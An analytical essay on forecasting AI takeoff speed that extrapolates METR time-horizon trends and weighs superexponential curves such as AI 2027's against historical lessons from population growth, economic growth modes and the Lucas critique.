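Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026, had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, about the most that the January suite can measure. A work month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so it takes 3.4 doublings. A work year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long and takes 7.0. Counting from the start of April 2026, METR's three doubling times give these dates:

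| Doubling time | To 167 hours | Date | To 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 days | January 2027 | 620 days | December 2027 |
| 131 days | 440 days | June 2027 | 910 days | September 2028 |
| 196 days | 660 days | January 2028 | 1,370 days | December 2029 |

Each date needs an error band. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in the middle row puts the work month 360 to 540 days away and the work year 750 to 1,120 days away. The starting point is also uncertain, often by a factor of two in either direction, because it depends on the choice of tasks. A factor of two shifts each date by one doubling time, which is 131 days in the middle row. If the two errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives roughly 440 ± 160 days for the work month and 910 ± 230 for the work year. They are only approximately independent, since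 the same tasks affect both.

The choice of window affects the work-year forecast more than statistical error does. The band around the middle row runs from 680 to 1,140 days, while the forecasts from the three windows range from 620 to 1,370. A forecast that gives only one doubling time and its confidence interval therefore understates the uncertainty. A better forecast shows results from at least two windows and states what would have to be true for each trend to continue.

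METR's newer measurements allow the extrapolation to start from a later date. By Faisal's account, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work month after about seven months, in April 2027, and a work year of 2,000 hours after about twenty, in May 2028. Both dates fall between the top two rows of the table. These are forecasts about tasks of the kind METR uses, and the 2,000-hour forecast extends the scale as well as the trend, because no task in METR's January suite takes a person more than 30 hours.

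### How forecast errors grow

METR's interval for the doubling time shows how much the estimate would vary with a different set of tasks. It does not account for the possibility that the trend changes after the last measurement. The best evidence on how often that happens comes from technologies with longer records than AI.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and solar panels. They went back to earlier years in each record, fitted six rival formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what later happened. The two best-known formulas are

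Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−kt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

where t is time, x is the total quantity produced so far, and B, k and w are constants that differ between technologies. Moore's law makes costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close because production tended to grow exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with k equal to wg. The two formulas then fit the past equally well, and their forecasts differ only if production stops growing at its usual rate. AI horizons and compute have also grown exponentially together, so we can't use a trend in time to predict how slower compute growth would affect horizons.

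Farmer and François Lafond took up the size of the errors in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). Using data on 53 technologies, they treated progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A good or bad year is never made up later. The next year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

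K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate between now and the forecast date. The second comes from error in the estimate of μ, and it grows with the square of the distance because a wrong slope puts the line further off the further it is extended. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next, which widens the errors further. When they tested the theory on past data, scaling each technology's errors by its own K, the errors for very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution.

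The formula works for horizons if y is log₂ h. Suppose a forecaster has three years of data, average growth of 2.8 doublings a year (the 131-day doubling time) and a K of one doubling. Expected growth over the next two years is 5.6 doublings, with a standard error of √(2 + 4/3), or 1.8. A 16-hour horizon would then grow to about 760 hours, with a one-standard-error range of roughly 210 to 2,700 hours. A K of one may be too low, because the horizon grew by half a doubling in the 14 months after GPT-4 and then by four doublings a year.

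Short windows also make forecasts less precise. With the same K, the standard error of a two-year forecast is 2.0 doublings with two years of data and 1.6 with seven. The longer window is better if growth has been steady apart from random shocks. But if the average rate changed in 2024 by, say, one doubling a year, a forecast from the old rate will be off by two doublings after two years, and the extra data will have made the forecast worse.

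The random walk also affects where the forecast should start. A regression forecast continues the fitted line, so if the latest model is one doubling above the line, the forecaster expects later models to fall back to it. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value, which keeps the lead. This makes sense if the model really is ahead of the trend, but not if METR's measurement happened to be too high. When a measurement is as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6, it is sensible to start between the fitted line and the latest value.

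### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters often defend extrapolation by saying that it has predicted near-term AI capabilities better than experts' unaided intuition. The time-horizon trend has been public long enough for a first test. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper appeared. That is about 2.6 doublings, or one every 106 days. A doubling time of 207 days would have predicted growth by a factor of only 2.5.

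A second test starts from Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. Extending it to early September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, gives 13 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 22 hours with 131 days and 44 hours with 89 days. METR's new suite put recent models at about a work week, or 40 hours. The shortest window's forecast of 44 hours was closest, while the longest window's forecast of 13 hours was too low by a factor of three. The change of suite makes this comparison rough, but both tests suggest that extending the long trend underestimates later horizons.

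*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction at first. Its horizon curve was superexponential. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that tdo (2025) started that summer, one commenter estimated from the curve a horizon of about four hours at 80% success by the end of the year, when GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of August. The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a predicted year of progress took about 18 months. A later assessment raised the figure to about 75%.

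Opinion of the scenario changed in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, and describes this as several months ahead of AI 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". These judgments concern the speed-up of research rather than benchmark scores, so they do not cancel the earlier grades. Naam calculates that the original scenario overstates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can do, though its authors had warned that benchmark tasks and real work might differ widely.

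Expert judgement has tended to err on the low side. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and forecasters with strong records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating*. METR estimated the total speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison is imperfect because METR attributes most, but not all, of that speed-up to AI.

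These results don't cleanly test extrapolation against intuition, because the experts could see the published trends and nobody had fixed in advance which trend line would represent extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues' long trend was too low, the AI 2027 curve was too high in 2025, and the trend since 2024 was about right. The record of extrapolation should also include Hanson's 2012 extrapolation, which put human-level AI at least a century away.

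Energy technology offers a fairer comparison. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, checked expert and model-based forecasts against actual costs in 2019. Formulas such as Moore's and Wright's laws came closer than the experts, although both approaches underestimated progress for nearly all the technologies. This evidence and the AI record so far suggest that a fitted trend is a better default than an expert's judgment for forecasting benchmark results a year or so ahead. A takeoff forecast may need to cover several years, however, and AI has no comparable record over that span. The Farmer–Lafond formula gives reason to expect much larger errors there.

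## Turning a trend into a takeoff speed

A fitted trend gives a date for every level of capability, and the takeoff speed follows from the gap between two of those dates. A forecaster can calculate the gap with the formula for extending the trend, using the lower of the two levels as the starting point instead of today's horizon. The forecaster can therefore be wrong about the timeline and still be right about the takeoff speed. For example, if METR has overestimated today's horizon by a factor of two, both dates move later by one doubling time, but the gap stays the same.

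Takeoff speed can be measured as the time between AI that can do month-long tasks and AI that can do year-long tasks. A work year is 12 work months, so the time horizon has to double about 3.6 times. That takes about 320 days at METR's shortest doubling time of 89 days, 470 days if the doubling time is 131 days, and 700 days if it is 196 days. All three trends are exponential with a constant doubling time, yet even the slowest covers the gap in less than two years.

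The choice of end points matters as much as the choice of trend. If AI will transform research only when it can handle ten-year tasks, the takeoff from month-long tasks requires another 3.3 doublings and lasts between 1.7 and 3.7 years in total.

### When smooth progress has sudden effects

A measure of AI capability can improve steadily while AI's practical effects increase abruptly. Suppose a research project has 100 steps, an AI agent has to get every one right, and its error rate per step halves every four months. With an error rate of 8%, the agent completes about one project in 4,000. Eight months later, the error rate is 2% and the agent completes 13% of projects. After another year, it completes 78%. Most of the increase came in that final year, although the error rate kept halving every four months as before. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which would make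 the change less abrupt.

Prices can have a similar effect. If the cost of having AI do a job falls from $400 to $200, $100 and then $50 in successive years, an employer who pays a person $90 for the same job has no financial reason to switch until the last cut, when switching would save $40.

Economists worry about a more drastic threshold in the strength of feedback. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes a "knife edge" in some growth models. If a parameter α is slightly below 1, diminishing returns make growth settle down, but if it is above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. The essay objects that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from assuming α is above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for AI research. In its model, improvements arrive at random times, and an explosion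 is certain if the returns to research effort are above 1 and impossible otherwise.

Crossing that threshold makes a sharp difference only in the very long run, however. In the feedback equation dA/dt = cA^(1+e), e is above 0 exactly when those returns are above 1. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 13.9 years when e is −0.1, 10 years when it is 0, and 7.5 years when it is 0.1. Only the last case reaches infinity in finite time, but a thousandfold improvement takes less than twice as long in the slowest case as in the fastest. An abrupt takeoff would need returns well above 1, or some other change at about the same time, such as AI taking over the last research tasks that still needed people.

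A trend line cannot show where any of these thresholds lies. Forecasters have to estimate that separately, and informed people disagree widely. Two members of one forecasting team estimated the time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers at an AI company. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half, and Eli Lifland's was ten years.

### Doublings that get shorter

Jurkovic and Lifland needed those thresholds for the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their simplest method started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and extended the trend to the threshold. They gave a 40–45% probability to the trend being superexponential, with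 each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65. In general, if the first doubling takes d and each later one takes q times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

d + dq + dq² + … + dqⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time approaches d/(1 − q). For d = 4.5 months and q = 0.9, that is 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit between April 2025 and January 2029. This is again hyperbolic growth, with e of about 0.15.

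| Horizon at 80% success | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18 |
| 1.5 work months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 work years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

The two curves are four months apart at a horizon of eight hours but imply very different takeoff speeds after that. Going from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's takes 28 months if the doubling time stays constant and 8 months if it shrinks. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns tasks far longer than any METR had data for.

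The infinity matters little because the forecasters stopped using the curve once it reached their threshold. They also sped up every curve to account for AI's growing help with research, so even the curve they labelled "exponential" was superexponential in calendar time.

### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized both the curve and the reasons for choosing it in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One reason was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, but this counts against acceleration. If older models waited seven months for release and newer ones wait one, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another reason was the faster growth in horizons since 2024, which fits a one-time change to a faster exponential just as well.

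The forecasters had also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal was sceptical of this because AI learns from examples, and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

In a long reply, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, conceded that its original reasoning was underdeveloped but said that it should have given superexponential growth *more* weight, for two reasons. The first was a better version of the argument about skills. Very long projects depend mainly on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and an AI that learns to do these well can apply them to projects of any length. The second was based on the definition of a time horizon. METR measures task length by how long people take, so an AI that outdoes people at tasks of every length would have no length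 at which it starts to fail too often, and its horizon would be infinite. If AI gets to that point with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than any exponential.

That second argument is sound, given the definition, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins, which the model also needs. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial at tasks of weeks to months, while the model's curve bends from 15 minutes onwards. The argument also implies that the horizon becomes infinite because of how it is defined. It would rise sharply as AI became more reliable than people on long projects, even if AI was improving no faster than before on other measures. The group did not expect the ECI to reach infinity. An infinite horizon would therefore be weak evidence that vastly superhuman AI was only months away.

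Titotal also objected that the date of the infinity, d/(1 − q), does not depend on the starting horizon. One Reddit user cut that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for superhuman coders. The group replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone, because on such a curve the doubling time depends on the level AI has reached. This answer holds up. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and on the same curve a doubling at that level would take about 16 years, so the infinity would be more than 160 years away.

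Even with this reply, the date still depends entirely on d and q, which is a practical weakness. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.85 moves the infinity from 45 months away to 30, and raising it to 0.95 moves it to 90. Yet the original code used 0.9 in every simulation. Lifland later allowed q to vary, and the group's next model used a central value of 0.92.

The available data could hardly have determined q. METR's record then had 11 points, and titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. Both curves passed close to all the points, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year. In all, titotal drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible argument about which data to trust. On the fastest, superhuman coders arrive within about a year. Extending METR's long-run trend gives 2031 with Jurkovic's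 threshold and 2035 with Lifland's, and on a curve that levels off they never arrive. The group agreed with this part of the critique.

Waiting has not yet made the steady curve and the shrinking-doublings curve much easier to tell apart. Ignoring the allowance for AI's help with research, they were only 0.7 doublings apart in September 2026, 17 months after the start, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a single measured horizon. By October 2027 the gap will be almost four doublings, and measurements should be able to distinguish the curves if METR has long enough tasks.

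The most damaging finding came from running the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI help, which makes no sense because nobody had to use the tools. The error came from a bug in the code. The forecasters had meant the *extra* speed from AI to grow at a steady percentage rate, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 for superhuman coders, which gives a total multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code instead made the whole multiplier grow this way, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast for superhuman coders nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons fairly well, though the group admitted that this was partly luck and that it had not checked the fit before publication.

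After further corrections, some of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median forecast with Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group described revisions of this size as normal in a young field and argued that the alternative to a flawed model is unaided intuition. titotal saw them as a reason not to base life decisions on the model and to prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

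The criticisms titotal made of the particular model were largely right. Neither the data nor the arguments singled out its curve, and errors in a few hundred lines of code shifted its forecast by more than two years. The broader claim that horizons may grow superexponentially is still plausible, because the data do not count against it and the definition of a horizon gives some reason to expect it eventually. A forecaster can reasonably give it substantial weight, but should then vary both the rate at which doubling times shrink and the horizon at which they start shrinking.

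The exchange also makes AI 2027's poor record in 2025 weaker evidence about the timelines model than it seemed. Commentators that year compared new AI models with a curve that the group had drawn separately from the timelines model. That curve contained another coding error and, for 2025, ran well above the timelines model's central path.

### The population curve of 1960

Superexponential extrapolation has a much longer history outside AI. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's team suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may improve its own living conditions and grow faster. This leads to the feedback equation with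 e close to 1, whose solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

N is the population, t₀ is the date at which it becomes infinite, and K and k are constants. In the best fit, k was 0.99, K was 179 billion and t₀ was late 2026, give or take five and a half years. On this curve, the population doubles each time the time left until t₀ halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years and the one after it about 17. The team named Friday, 13 November 2026 as the day the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

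The curve fit well, with actual populations typically differing from it by about 7%. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors shrink as the date approaches, but each is between an eighth and a quarter of the time then remaining. Similarly, Li and colleagues find that in their random model of AI progress, a forecaster's percentage uncertainty about the time left stays constant, even if the forecaster knows all the model's parameters.

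World population has since fallen below the curve. Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The 1960 curve implied only 1.7% for 1968, so the population at first ran ahead of it. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. For about 25 years after the growth rate began to fall, the forecast would have looked good to anyone who checked only the size of the population. Forecasters who want early warning that a superexponential trend is failing should therefore watch the growth rate. The curve passed 10.3 billion in 2009, but the United Nations now expects the population to peak near that figure in the mid-2080s, as Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026)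 reports.

Von Foerster's team had said that escaping the curve would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and had expected that to take a deliberate system of control. The global birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Feedback between population and technology has two parts. More people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people. By the late twentieth century, families in most of the world were using their extra income to live better instead of having more children, so the second part stopped working.

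The failure shows that a close fit over two millennia doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for the next few decades. The stated error of five and a half years covered the scatter of past estimates around the curve, but not the possibility that people's behavior would change. The failure is not evidence that the earlier acceleration wasn't real, or that hyperbolic growth can't continue for long periods. It also doesn't refute the claim that more researchers produce more ideas, because the number of births fell short, not the number of ideas per person.

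A narrower doubt is how long the pattern had lasted. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* refits population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. If so, the 1960 curve drew on about 260 years of hyperbolic growth rather than two thousand.

### Growth modes and random explosions

World output has a different history from population because income per person has grown too. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as three steady exponentials, which he called hunting, farming and industry, rather than one accelerating curve. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

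The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, so another hundredfold speed-up would give a doubling time of 55 days. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a growth mode within a century, and his caution was justified because he had only two past transitions to go on. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), which presented an earlier version of the idea, put the next doubling time anywhere between a month and four years.

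Hanson's growth modes can produce a fast takeoff without any feedback in the equations. In his account, the faster mode exists from early on but is too small to notice until it overtakes the slower one. If modes kept following one another on the same pattern, the lengths of whole modes would form a shrinking geometric series. Eight doublings of 15 years take 120 years, eight in the next mode take about 14 months, and eight in the one after that take four days.

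Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that the speed of modern growth could result from either continuous acceleration or a shift to a new growth mode. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If growth accelerates continuously, the steady growth of recent decades is evidence that the acceleration has stalled. If growth comes in modes, steady growth is normal between transitions and doesn't indicate when the next one will start.

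Both readings have to cope with wars, plagues and luck, which a smooth curve leaves out. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built randomness into the hyperbola. In simplified form, his model of world output y is

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where s and δ are constants and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Random shocks accumulate, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything that follows. When Roodman simulated history repeatedly from 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one run and had still not done so by 5000 CE in others.

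Fitting the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 gives a B of 0.55, so each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. By that rule alone, the next doubling would take 13 years, and all future doublings, including that one, would take about 41 years in total, ending around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In that model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

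Roodman is right not to take that last number at face value. It allows for random shocks and for error in the fitted constants, but it depends on the equation being right. He tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to each date and comparing its forecast with the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. A correct model would be unlikely to miss in the same direction so many times in a row. Growth rose more suddenly in the industrial revolution than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

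Roodman still thinks the exercise is informative. In standard growth models, growth is steady only if the economist assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, the economy almost always speeds up or shrinks. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could collapse as well as grow explosively.

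Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for the long acceleration and the steady growth since. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology, so all the inputs reinforced one another. Once birth rates fell, higher output no longer led to more people. If AI could do the work of people, companies could turn output into labour again by buying more chips, and many of the same growth models would then predict explosive growth. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, similarly suggests that AI might put growth back on course for a singularity by turning money into researchers.

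Which part of the long-run growth record is relevant to AI takeoff therefore depends on how fully AI can replace people. The acceleration before the twentieth century is a relevant precedent if AI can replace researchers and other workers almost completely. If important tasks still need people, the better guide is the period since birth rates fell, when growth did not accelerate even though ideas and capital kept accumulating.

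## Structural breaks and the Lucas critique

The fall in birth rates that ended the hyperbolic growth of world population was a structural break. The process behind the series changed, so relations fitted to the old data stopped holding. Economists have studied such breaks for decades, and their experience counts against both extending fitted relations blindly and relying on many of the causal models meant to replace them.

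### The Phillips curve

In the 1950s and 1960s economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Many took this relation, the Phillips curve, to mean that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation, and the large forecasting models of the time implied the same. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that simulations with those models could not show what effects such a policy would have.

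In his explanation, a seller sees the price of her own goods at once but learns about the general price level only later. When her price rises, demand for her goods may have gone up, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, which is not. Since she can't tell, she attributes part of the rise to each. Inflation therefore raises output, and with it employment, only when it comes as a surprise:

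output above normal = m × b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here b is how strongly sellers respond when they believe their own market has improved, and m is the share of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose m × b is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output to 1% above normal, and an economist who plots the data finds a reliable line with a slope of 0.5. Extending that line, the economist predicts that permanent 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal. But once people expect 6%, the bracket is zero and output returns to normal. More data from the years of low inflation would only have made the economist more confident in the line, because it was correct for those years.

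The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model,

m = V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of individual prices relative to one another and W is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If V and W are equal, m is one half. If a new policy makes the general price level erratic enough to triple W, m falls to a quarter, and the same surprise moves output half as much.

The Lucas critique is the general form of this argument. People's decisions depend on the rules they expect to face, so relations fitted under one set of rules may not hold under another. For example, economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for business investment by treating the credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to expire has an extra reason to invest before it does. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would have an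 effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gave.

Lucas's remedy was to model how behaviour depends on the policy rule, using parameters that stay fixed when the rule changes. In the Phillips curve example, b depends on factors such as how easily firms can store goods, and V depends on ordinary fluctuations in individual markets. Lucas saw no reason for a new inflation policy to change either much. Expected inflation and W do depend on the policy, so the forecaster has to recalculate them. The remedy works only for rules that people understand, since nobody can predict how people will react to a series of unannounced decisions.

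Lucas aimed this argument at forecasts of the effects of policy changes. He granted that the same models predicted the next few quarters well. Forecasters achieved this by refitting their equations often, ignoring data from before 1947 and shifting each forecast by the size of recent errors. If the true parameters drift, these habits keep short-term errors small, but uncertainty grows without limit as forecasts extend further ahead. This is another reason not to rely on the time-horizon trend's good short-term record when forecasting a five-year takeoff.

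### When causal models lose

The remedy assumes that economists can find the stable parameters and estimate them well enough to forecast. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three leading exchange rate models that fit past data well. The models explained the dollar's value by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one also included trade balances.

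Meese and Rogoff had monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 for the dollar against the German mark, the pound, the yen and a basket of currencies. They fitted each model to the data up to November 1976 and forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added a month of data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this until the data ran out. They also gave the models a large advantage by using the actual future values of money supply, income and the other inputs, which no real forecaster could have known. They compared the models' forecasts with those of a random walk, which here predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is today.

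None of the models did significantly better than the random walk. In one version of the test, which used price levels instead of money supplies, the random walk's typical error in forecasting the mark twelve months ahead was 13%, compared with 15% to 18% for the three models. A few variants were slightly more accurate than the random walk for a particular currency and forecast length, but not consistently. The random walk also forecast poorly, with a typical error of 18% for the yen after a year.

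Extrapolating the trend did not reliably improve forecasts either. Meese and Rogoff also tried a random walk with drift, which extends the average past change. It did slightly better than the random walk without drift for the pound over six and twelve months, but much worse for the yen and the basket.

Meese and Rogoff could not say for certain why the models failed. Eight years of data may have been too few to estimate the parameters precisely. The oil shocks and policy changes may have shifted the parameters, although Meese and Rogoff pointed out that such shifts alone would not necessarily explain why a random walk predicted better. Or the models may have left out something important, such as a good measure of expectations.

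*Was It Real?* (1985) reports that the dollar models did "somewhat less badly" in later data. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list several papers in which models based on the Taylor rule forecast better than a random walk. The Taylor rule is a formula for how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and output. Lucas might have approved of models based on it because they describe the policy rule explicitly.

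Exchange rates are also unusually hard to forecast. Traders buy or sell as soon as they learn anything that predicts a currency's value, which removes most of the predictable movement. Nothing comparable removes the predictable part of AI progress. Still, the experiment shows that a plausible causal model can fit past data yet forecast no better than a rule that uses no economics, even with perfect information about the model's inputs.

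### Why simple rules recover faster

The puzzle is not limited to currencies. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* notes that models with causal information should have smaller errors than pure extrapolation but do not, and traces discussion of such problems back to 1924. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) attributes most forecast failures to location shifts, which are changes in the average level or growth rate around which a series moves.

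A model can omit an important cause and still forecast without bias, provided that cause stays near its usual average. If the average changes, the forecasts keep missing in the same direction. This happens even to a model that was exactly right before the shift, because its forecasts keep moving back towards the old average.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI's time horizon gains 0.9 doublings for each doubling of compute, plus one doubling a year from new ideas. Compute doubles twice a year, so the horizon grows by 2.8 doublings a year. Then the contribution from ideas drops to 0.4 doublings, and growth falls to 2.2. A forecaster who uses the old equation with the correct figure for compute will overestimate growth by 0.6 doublings every year until she revises the equation. Another forecaster assumes that next year's growth will equal last year's. He makes the same error in the first year,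 but after that his forecasts take the shift into account because last year's growth already includes it, and he doesn't need to know what caused it.

His method has a price, because last year's growth also includes last year's luck. If d is the size of the shift and s is the standard deviation of the random part of each year's growth, the average squared errors after the first year are

old causal model: d² + s²

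last year's growth: 2s²

The simple rule is better when d is larger than s. With d at 0.6 and s at 0.3, the causal model's error is 0.45 and the simple rule's is 0.18. With s at 1, the errors are 1.36 and 2, so the causal model is better despite being outdated. Averaging several recent growth rates reduces the noise but makes the forecast slower to adjust.

Castle and Hendry's *Seeing into the Future* gives examples from the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath. It plots successive two-year forecasts of American GDP that kept turning upwards while output fell, with errors that persisted until close to the bottom of the recession. It also shows that, for Britain between 2008 and 2012, a method designed to adapt quickly gave much less biased forecasts of the next quarter's GDP than a conventional method did.

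Quick adaptation helps only after the break, though. A shift that comes after a forecast is published reduces the simple rule's accuracy as much as the causal model's, and Clements and Hendry concede that their simplest rule tracks events rather than forecasting them. This is a good reason to refit AI trends often, but refitting doesn't help someone who must decide today whether AI will take one year or five to progress from month-long to year-long tasks.

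A method can also forecast well without describing the world correctly. Castle and Hendry warn against using their adaptive method as an economic model, especially for policy. Hendry and Mizon (2012) write that understanding how an economy works is essential for good policy advice but not necessarily for accurate forecasts. Predicting how a cap on compute would affect AI progress requires a causal model, even if, without a cap, last year's growth rate would better predict next year's horizon.

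A forecaster who knows that a break is coming should trust the trend less, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to trust any particular model of what comes afterwards. She still needs evidence that the model captures the right causes and that its parameters will hold after the break.

### If compute grows more slowly

AI time horizons have grown while companies rapidly increased their compute and research staff. If either grows more slowly, horizon growth should slow too. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, which may eventually be limited by power supplies, capital or the growth of the wider economy.

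Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect of such a break on METR's time horizon. In their model, a longer horizon takes more effective compute, which grows in two ways. Companies use more compute to train models, and they use more compute for experiments that improve the algorithms. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithmic efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute also keeps growing. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the model reduces to

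growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, meaning the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. The returns to research effort, r, are here the number of times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of experimental compute. With their estimate of 0.454 for γ and an earlier estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI, each doubling of compute brings about 0.89 doublings of the horizon. More importantly, the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and its doubling time becomes twice as long.

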